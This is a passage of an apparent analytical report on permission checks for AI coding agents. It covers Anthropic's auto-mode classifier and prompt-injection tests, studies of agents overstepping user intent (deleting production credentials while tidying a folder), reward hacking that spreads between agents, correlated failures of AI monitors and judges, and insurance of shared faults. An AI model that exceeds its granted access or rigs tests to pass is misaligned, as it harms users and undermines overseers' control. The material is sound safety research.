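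Anthropic had already brought in two outside organisations. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

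In Trajectory Labs' prompt injection test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models resisted almost as well with the safeguards off, when an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. The test also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the true success rate of attacks in new scenarios could still be as high as 4%.

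*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully independent test with a much worse result. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the request doesn't specify how far the agent may go. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. Over a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode didn't review edits to files inside the project. Among the actions it did review, auto mode missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

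Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17% missed in real use, because the tasks are so different. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic announced the improvements in August. But it shows that a classifier's catch rate depends on the type of dangerous command. It may stop nine in ten commands that are obviously dangerous, but only two in ten that are dangerous because they go beyond what the user meant.

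Nobody gave these ambiguous tasks to people, so we don't know whether people would do better. They might, because users know what they meant, and a second judge is valuable when it knows something the first doesn't.

The August article also omits the false-block rate for the 1,053-person study. Without it, the catch rate is hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. Anthropic's earlier false-block rate of 0.4% on real actions is reassuring, but the 31.9% rate on ambiguous tasks is high enough to make many users go back to running without checks.

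The testers' low score is also open to doubt, because they had no code to lose. This objection has some force, but real developers have deadlines and other reasons to click through approval prompts, and the testers had some reason to be careful because they knew they were being watched.

A different experiment suggests that people can do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those 7.

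Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, but their task was easier. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of good ones. Some of Yan's seven actions were also fairly harmless. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call.

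Better prompts might therefore raise the catch rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an interface that explains what the pending action would lead to, given everything the agent has already done. People using it approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log. The difference in approvals is uncertain because the sample was small.

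Refusing an agent's request doesn't always prevent the harm. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The catch rate of a human reviewer or a classifier counts stopped commands, so it can overstate how much damage the check prevents.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 means something like deleting rows from a production database.

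Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

It's tempting to conclude that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. But these are shares of flagged sessions, and a team needs to know the harm per session:

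harm per session = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm + harm in sessions that nobody flagged

Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. (These numbers are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.) Leaving out unflagged harm, serious harm occurs in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto-mode sessions, so auto mode is slightly worse. Auto mode has a lower rate of serious harm only if the pipeline flags its sessions less than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The flagging rates could easily differ. For example, if the pipeline flags attempts as well as actual damage, every attempt that the classifier blocks adds a harmless session to the flagged auto-mode group and lowers the percentage of that group with serious harm.

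Harm per session also differs from harm per task. If an auto-mode session completes one and a half times as many tasks as a manual session, its 0.072% is equivalent to 0.048% for the same amount of work, and auto mode again has the lower harm rate.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anyone who follows this advice will use manual approval where the agent can do the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could go the other way if people who prefer manual approval are generally more careful.

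The production data are therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm. They are better evidence that manual approval doesn't reliably prevent harm, because sessions where users were approving actions still included serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested.

In practice, manual approval often doesn't mean that a person checks every command. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, so switching to it adds supervision for many users.

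### More code, but how much more software?

The main benefit that Anthropic reports is the 25% rise in pull requests, which may partly reflect who chose auto mode.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this bias can be. The study covers 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Before using any AI tools, the early adopters already produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Anyone comparing adopters with everyone else would have counted this existing difference as an effect of the tools.

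He and colleagues instead compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed as a control. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI use. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

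Even this careful approach produces a wide range of estimates. The simplest model gives an average effect of 42%, while two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. Because the effect of adopting AI at all is this uncertain, a raw comparison can't establish that auto mode has a 25% effect.

Human code review also became less common at the company. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Only 21% received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

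Reversals of earlier changes didn't become more common as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures don't capture undiscovered defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain, and that developers may use AI for safer changes. Reviewing finished code also differs from approving an agent's actions, which can do damage before anyone sees the code. Meanwhile, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months.

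Pull requests are only an intermediate step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

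Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* adds that the researchers didn't estimate how unattended agents affect releases, since those agents can't release software themselves. The 30% figure comes from autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing, testing and releasing. If code X and human effort H have equal weight, this gives

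output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises output by at most 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The two studies are consistent because they measure different stages of the same process. He and colleagues found a large increase in pull requests and a backlog at review. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. If auto mode really caused a 25% increase in pull requests and the gain shrank in the same proportion, releases would rise by about 8%.

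That is a rough guess, since releases on GitHub may be weak evidence about the private business software that Team customers write. But it suggests that a team shouldn't measure the value of auto mode by counting pull requests. If reviewing is the bottleneck, much of the benefit depends on whether developers use the attention they save on approval prompts to review the results.

### Limits set in advance

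A team can also restrict in advance what the agent can access, so that fewer actions need a check. Willison favours this approach and wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

There is good reason to want such limits even when nobody is attacking the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do in harmless requests, using about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios with no permission check switched on. In one test, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder, and three out of four agents deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials.

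In three products that let the agent continue by default, it went out of bounds in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. In a fourth, which stops and asks whether to continue, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so the software around a model can matter more than the model. These aren't real-world rates, because every scenario contains a trap. The products also differ in other ways, so asking may not account for the whole difference.

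In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded what the user had consented to when the request spelled it out, but did so 17.1% of the time when the request didn't. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for designing tests, because real users rarely write such statements. Teams could easily add them, though, and stating the limits seems to work better than telling a model the consequences of mistakes, which Derner found changed little.

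An AI system may not follow an instruction, so a team may want permission rules that software enforces. One group in Yan's experiment set their own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every request one by one and 54% for people who had an AI model filter the requests first.

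The rules were weak mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Every private-data action in the simulation went too far, so "never" would have blocked only actions that should have been blocked, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". The group that set rules felt just as much in control as the others. Their rules cut prompts from 18 to 11 but didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

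Yan compared whole designs, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. Only the comparison with one-by-one approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The group with the AI filter illustrates the danger of leaving the final decision to a person. The filter sent ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven unrequested ones, but users approved those seven 46% of the time.

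Software can also set the limits for each task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the agent needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. On 100 test tasks from an invented company, the model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%.

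Requiring more confidence before granting a permission makes either model stricter. The table shows four settings for Claude Haiku. Excess access is scored by counting each unnecessary permission as 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on its risk.

| Setting | Tasks with everything they need | Excess access per 100 tasks | Extra points per additional task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 78 | 67 | – |
| Strict | 86 | 91 | 3 |
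| Medium | 89 | 112 | 7 |
| Loosest | 90 | 288 | 176 |

Each of the first eight additional tasks adds three points of excess access, while the last one adds 176. With only 100 test tasks, the exact figures aren't reliable, but the pattern is a good reason to avoid the extremes. Somewhere before the loosest setting, it becomes better to have the AI system stop and ask for more access on a few tasks.

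Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold something necessary in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Even so, limits based on the user's department removed 28% of the risk-weighted access that agents would have with every permission, and adding the small model's task-by-task limits raised this to 84%. Some of that reduction comes from withholding access that a task needed.

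### When are the prompts still worth keeping?

The team's earlier example can combine these catch rates. The agent attempts two dangerous commands a month, each would cost $5,000, and answering prompts takes $4,000 of developers' time. Ignoring false blocks, replacing the prompts with an automated check is worth

$4,000 + $10,000 × (classifier's catch rate − person's catch rate)

| | Person stops 13.6% | Person stops 50% | Person stops 90% |
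|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stops 89% | +$11,540 | +$7,900 | +$3,900 |
| Classifier stops 19% | +$4,540 | +$900 | −$3,100 |

The 19% is the share of unsafe actions the classifier catches if it misses 81%, as in Ji and colleagues' test. With these costs, the prompts are worth keeping only if people catch at least 40 percentage points more than the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, they caught 75 points less. Even if real developers catch far more than the testers did, the automated check would probably still be better for ordinary work.

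The answer depends on how much a dangerous command would cost. At $50,000 each, the prompts are worth keeping if people catch at least 4 percentage points more of these commands than the classifier does. An attentive developer who knows the system might well manage that on an ambiguous change to a production database, so Anthropic's advice to review such changes in person is consistent with its case for auto mode. The team should remove the routine prompts but keep the classifier, which provides most of the value in the top row, and save human review for the few actions where a person has information that the classifier lacks.

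### What would a decisive trial measure?

The evidence lacks a trial that assigns permission modes at random to people doing real work. According to O'Reilly, METR has struggled to run controlled studies of AI tools because the keenest developers refuse to work without them. A trial of approval prompts would avoid part of this problem, since everyone would keep the agent. Anthropic is well placed to run one because it sets the starting mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. The company could randomise this setting for new users and compare them by the mode they were assigned, even if they later switched.

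The trial's main outcome should be serious unrequested harm per task started. Graders who don't know which mode a session used should look for this harm in a random sample of all sessions, so that the measure doesn't depend on flags. The trial should also measure false blocks, the time people spend on approvals and repairs, and how much of the finished work customers are still using a few months later.

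The classifier should run silently in the manual group, recording what it would have blocked. That would produce the same four-way table as Anthropic's experiment, but with real commands and developers who know their own code. If people catch much more than 5% of what the classifier misses, human review has a value that the first experiment couldn't detect. The researchers should report this percentage separately for ambiguous requests and production systems, where people are most likely to catch what the classifier misses.

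If serious harm occurs in 6 out of 10,000 manual sessions and auto mode halves that rate, such a trial would need about 78,000 sessions in each group to reliably detect the difference. No single team could run a trial that large, but a company with as many users as Anthropic could. Ideally, outside researchers would hold the data and publish the analysis plan in advance.

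## What changes when many systems or checks share the same faults?

Suppose a thousand companies run the same coding agent, and each deployment has about a 1% monthly chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about ten deployments fail in an average month, and more than 20 fail in only about one month out of 650.

Now suppose that half of this risk comes from a *common cause*, one fault or event that makes many systems or checks fail together, such as a bad update to the model. Each month there is a 0.5% chance that it takes down all thousand deployments. If it doesn't, each deployment still has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own. The expected number of failures is

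0.005 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 5 ≈ 10

The mean number of failures is the same, but there is now a 0.5% chance of total failure every month, or about 6% a year. With independent failures, that chance is practically zero. Ordinary months now have five failures instead of ten. Anyone who watches for a year will probably see only ordinary months and conclude that the agent is twice as reliable as it is.

If every failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is about $10,000 a month either way. But damage often grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose engineers can repair 50 deployments a month at $1,000 each, and every failure beyond that costs $10,000 because customers have to wait. The expected loss is still about $10,000 with independent failures, but it rises to about $52,700 with the common cause, because a total failure costs $9.55 million.

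Shared faults matter even to a company with one deployment. Its chance of failing is 1% whether or not it shares faults with others, but if 999 others fail at the same time, it has to wait for help it could otherwise hire right away. However, if a single patch repairs every deployment, a thousand identical failures may cost less than a thousand different ones.

### How often do two agents fail together?

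People often add a second agent to back up or check the first. How much this helps depends on how often both fail at the same task. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (August 2026) measured this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, using a preregistered study of 18,000 retail and finance missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent did its part and handed over to another, and ordinary code judged whether each had followed the rules.

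The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, with 6,000 missions for each pairing.

| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Both fail, when either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% |
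| Different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% |

The last column is misleading because it makes the same-vendor model look like the best partner. That model is weaker and often fails alone, which lowers the overlap. A fairer measure is the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The odds ratio was nearly 800 with the same model, about 130 with a different model from the same vendor, and about 110 with a model from a different vendor. Using a different model reduced the association a lot, but the further difference between the same vendor and a different one could easily be chance.

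In a handoff, bad work from the first agent can also cause the second to fail. To rule this out as the only reason agents fail together, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's work. In one of them, pairs running the same model still failed together on 83–85% of the missions where at least one failed.

Agents from different vendors also failed together more than twice as often as independent agents would, so sharing a model can't fully explain the joint failures. Some tasks are probably hard for every model. A team also can't assume the 90% figure holds for its own agents, because the models tested were small and failed more than a third of the time. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first, both agents failed on only 29% of the missions where at least one did.

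### When is it wrong to multiply reliabilities?

A common way to estimate the safety of a pair is to multiply. If two agents fail 39.4% and 37.2% of the time, multiplying gives a 14.6% chance that both fail. The correct formula is

chance that both fail = q₁q₂ + covariance

where q₁ and q₂ are the two failure rates. The covariance measures how far the failures go together, and here it adds almost 22 percentage points. Anyone who leaves it out will think a backup is far more useful than it is.

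The same goes for checks. If two automated checks each miss 10% of dangerous commands, only 1% would get past both if the misses were independent. If the misses overlapped as much as the failures of the same-model agents did, 9.5% would get past both. The second check would then add almost nothing, much as human approval added little to the classifier in Anthropic's experiment.

When agents share faults, multiplying their individual rates overstates the safety of backups and checks, but understates the reliability of a chain in which every agent must succeed. Multiplying the success rates of the same-model pair predicts that both succeed on 38% of missions, but both actually succeeded on 60% because their failures fell on the same missions.

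A cautious team could use the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which assume nothing about dependence, but these are often too wide to be useful. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, the share of tasks on which all four succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can go wrong.

In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. A standard model fitted to those figures estimates that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. But in another joint distribution with the same rates for single components and pairs, all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. No amount of data on single components and pairs can distinguish the two distributions.

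Suppose the true figure is 33.0%. With more data, the interval around the estimate narrows toward 39.2% instead. In simulations, a lower limit that should have been at or below the true figure in 95% of trials was there in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000. The analyst can't detect the error from the output, because the model fits all the data it uses.

The remedy is to record how often the relevant combinations succeed together. In a test with four workers on 717 missions, success rates for individual workers and pairs showed only that all four succeeded on between 50.8% and 55.7% of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed this range to 52.7–53.4%, before allowing for sampling error. If the team can run the whole arrangement together, it should count how often everything works.

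### Do more AI checkers help?

Having several AI models vote may strengthen a weak check less than their number suggests, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and adding a second training seed raised this by only 0.11.

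Different companies' models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Once the researchers accounted for other differences such as accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points across two sets of questions.

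When an AI model judges another model's answer, it marks the answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. As models improve, an AI checker may catch more errors overall, but other checkers are more likely to miss the errors that remain too.

Shared errors can also fall on the same people every time. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen at random and independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, but when models share errors, a good applicant whom one model underrates has much less chance of being rated fairly by another.

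*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The typical correlation between people's errors is 0.1–0.3. But the 0.77 doesn't measure shared faults alone, because when something surprising happens, even excellent forecasters are all wrong in the same direction.

As with human review, an extra check adds most when it uses different information from the other checks. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and checks their approvals against evidence in those cases. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to run tests the agent hasn't seen or look at which files a command would delete.

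### The part that doesn't average out

Independent errors often cancel out in a large group. If a thousand traders misjudge a share price independently, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is close to the truth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the errors are correlated.

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors. The sum of N errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

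variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, ρσ², is a floor that stays the same however many agents there are.

For language models that trade shares, Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single agent's error (σ²) at 0.021 and the floor, below which adding agents cannot reduce the variance, at 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the agents' errors. Averaging ten such agents would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a million would still leave it at 0.010. If their errors were independent, averaging ten agents would reduce it to 0.002.

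These figures come from seven models, which each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the price and the true value, then correlated the remainders for each pair of models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs aren't independent evidence, because each model appears in six of them. Some of the remainder may also be a sensible response to price trends or analysts' views rather than error.

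Correlation can be useful when the shared judgement is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely.

The researchers then gave every agent the same misleading commentary each round, telling them that their signal of fair value was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower estimate. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap with random traders. The models' orders always pushed the price in the right direction with neutral commentary, but did so only 42–68% of the time with the misleading commentary.

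The evidence is thin, covering three model families in a single simulated market, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. Each run used only one model family, so the results can't show whether a mix of families would have resisted better. But they show why a team should track what its agents read as well as which model they run. A thousand coding agents that consult the same poisoned documentation page share a source of error even if they run ten different models.

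### When agents copy each other

Agents can also fail together because one picks up bad behaviour from another, whereas a shared fault can affect agents that have no contact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the error, while a cheating agent returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

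When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there, 59 still cheated. Nobody has yet shown that deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread, and Vaid suggests testing this.

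Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. When the record did not show that the system had accepted the cheat, one warning reduced cheats from 61 among 80 agents to 12, and two warnings reduced them to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if there was no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was planted to cheat. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

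The spread from that one planted cheat is probably smaller than it looks. The 11% is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheat had only six neighbours, so most of the first wave can't have copied it. Vaid found in a separate experiment that seeing honest teammates fail the test also leads some agents to cheat. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence of copying.

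The results also vary a lot between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, there was no cheating. The first cheat was usually planted, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an outbreak would start in ordinary work.

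Whether an outbreak dies out depends on R, the average number of further cases each case causes. If R is below 1, a single case leads to 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases in total, counting itself, which is 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. Small reductions in contact can therefore matter a lot when R is close to 1, but they do nothing against a bad update that reaches every agent directly.

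### How insurers price shared faults

Insurers have to price this dependence. They call many claims from one event *accumulation*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence of losses among the standard conditions for insuring something, because it makes a large pool predictable. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) gives the usual rule that if customers' losses are independent, a pool's relative variation falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of customers.

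Suppose an insurer covers the thousand deployments from the opening example and pays $100,000 for each failure. Expected claims are about $12 million a year with or without the common cause. If failures are independent, $2 million covers the claims in all but about one month in 650. With the common cause, the insurer needs $100 million in case all the deployments fail at once. If investors want 8% a year for tying up that money, the insurance costs about $8 million a year more. Doubling the number of customers doesn't help, because it also doubles the loss when they all fail together.

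In practice, insurers mostly avoid the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Insurers respond by excluding some losses, such as those from large outages at a model provider, and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers model errors up to $50 million, while the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some contributors to the Trout report work for insurers that stand to gain from a larger market, but the low limits suggest insurers' caution is real.

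Insurers also have few losses to learn from. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial in which AI wouldn't yet rank among the top 20 causes of commercial claims. Some losses are hard to trace to AI, and insurers may record others as cyber or product claims. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause accumulated losses, but identifying them doesn't show how likely each one is.

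Even with perfect records, we would learn little about rare failures that affect every deployment at once. Five years of data on a thousand deployments contain 60,000 deployment-months of evidence about separate failures, but only 60 months of evidence about a shared cause that affects them all. If such a failure has a 0.5% chance of happening each month, there is a 74% probability that it never happens in those five years. Sixty months without one are also compatible with a chance of nearly 5% a month, almost ten times the true figure. The older data are also weak evidence about newer models.

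Insurers can still learn something about a risk without a long history of losses. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers rated accidents fairly accurately by the 1970s, despite very limited data. They credit inspections and engineering staff for part of that success, and want insurers to do similar work for AI, using tests, disaster scenarios and maps of which businesses depend on which providers. A team can make the same kind of map for its own agents. It should also read its policy's exclusions, since the team bears any loss the policy doesn't cover.

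### Which remedies are worth their cost?

Using different models helps only if the second model is good enough. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, replacing the second agent with a weaker model weakened the association between the two agents' failures, but the share of missions on which both failed rose slightly, from 36.3% to 38.2%. A model of similar quality from another vendor lowered that share to 33.1%. This was a modest gain, because the share would have been about 14% if the agents had failed independently.

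Diversity does more to prevent a total failure than to lower the average loss. Suppose half of the thousand deployments switch to a second model, and each model has its own 0.5% monthly chance of a fault that disables all its deployments. If these faults are independent, the chance of losing every deployment drops from 0.5% to 0.0025%, but the chance of losing at least half doubles to about 1%. Because even 500 failures overwhelm the engineers, the expected loss falls only from $52,700 to $50,700, using the repair costs from the opening example.

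A second provider helps most during outages, because its model can take over when the first provider's model goes offline. It helps less when the first model gives a wrong answer that the second would give too.

Separate permissions limit what a shared fault can damage. If each agent can reach only its own project, a thousand faulty agents can damage a thousand projects but can't all corrupt the same database. Backups need separate credentials too, or they can be lost along with the original, as PocketOS's were. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues from a mathematical model that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the shared part of the risk from irreversible actions. This conclusion partly assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. An approval prompt before the action can stop it if the person reads the prompt, but restricting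 access works without anyone's attention.

Staggered updates are the best value when the common cause is a faulty release. If the provider first updates 40 of the thousand deployments and waits, a fault affects only those 40 instead of all thousand. The expected loss in the example falls from $52,700 a month to about $5,200. This works only if the fault becomes apparent before the next group updates, so it does little against a flaw that attackers discover months later. Staggering also delays good updates, which is a serious drawback when an update closes a security hole, so urgent security fixes may need a much shorter wait.

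Caps on simultaneous action limit the damage from faults, whatever their source. Suppose the thousand deployments together delete about six databases an hour during working hours. A cap of 20 an hour would almost never delay ordinary work, but if a fault made every agent start deleting at once, and someone noticed within two hours, at most 40 databases would be lost. Trout and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for whole populations of agents, modelled on trading halts at stock exchanges. The cap should cover only actions that are hard to undo, because a general cap would also hold agents back when they should all act at once, as when Ross and colleagues' traders corrected a mispriced share.

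A single customer can't take most of these measures alone. A team can separate permissions and cap its own agents, but only the provider can stagger a model update across everyone who uses it. Each company also has a reason to choose the best model available, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. Nagaraj and Lee find that organisations which can infect one another will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others.

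## When should a limit on harm override a positive expected value?

A company can survive a deleted database and can usually estimate the cost. An expected-value calculation is much less useful when giving an AI system more autonomy might, very rarely, cause enormous harm, such as a shared fault that takes down a whole country's payment system.

Suppose a company wants to let AI agents run part of such a system without human approval. This would be worth $50 million a year, but it might also cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 10 million a year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

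| Chance of disaster per year | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | +$49.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | +$49 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | +$40 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | −$50 million |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the break-even point lies between them. A more accurate estimate of the benefit won't help much, because even doubling the extension's value would only move the break-even point to 1 in 10,000.

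Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on how they are averaged. If both experts are equally credible, the expected loss is the average of $100,000 and $100 million, or $50.05 million, so the extension has a small expected net loss. The pessimist's estimate accounts for 99.9% of that $50.05 million. Averaging the orders of magnitude instead gives a chance of disaster of about 1 in 316,000 and an expected net gain of about $47 million. The company won't learn much by waiting, because even if the pessimist is right, there is a 99.9% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster.

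Expected value can't rank the options when each has some chance of an infinite loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a standard risk assessment would appear to give the harm infinite severity. Any chance of it would then outweigh any finite benefit. But refusing to release the model might also have a tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped to stop one, and the expected loss would then be infinite either way.

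### What a harm limit does

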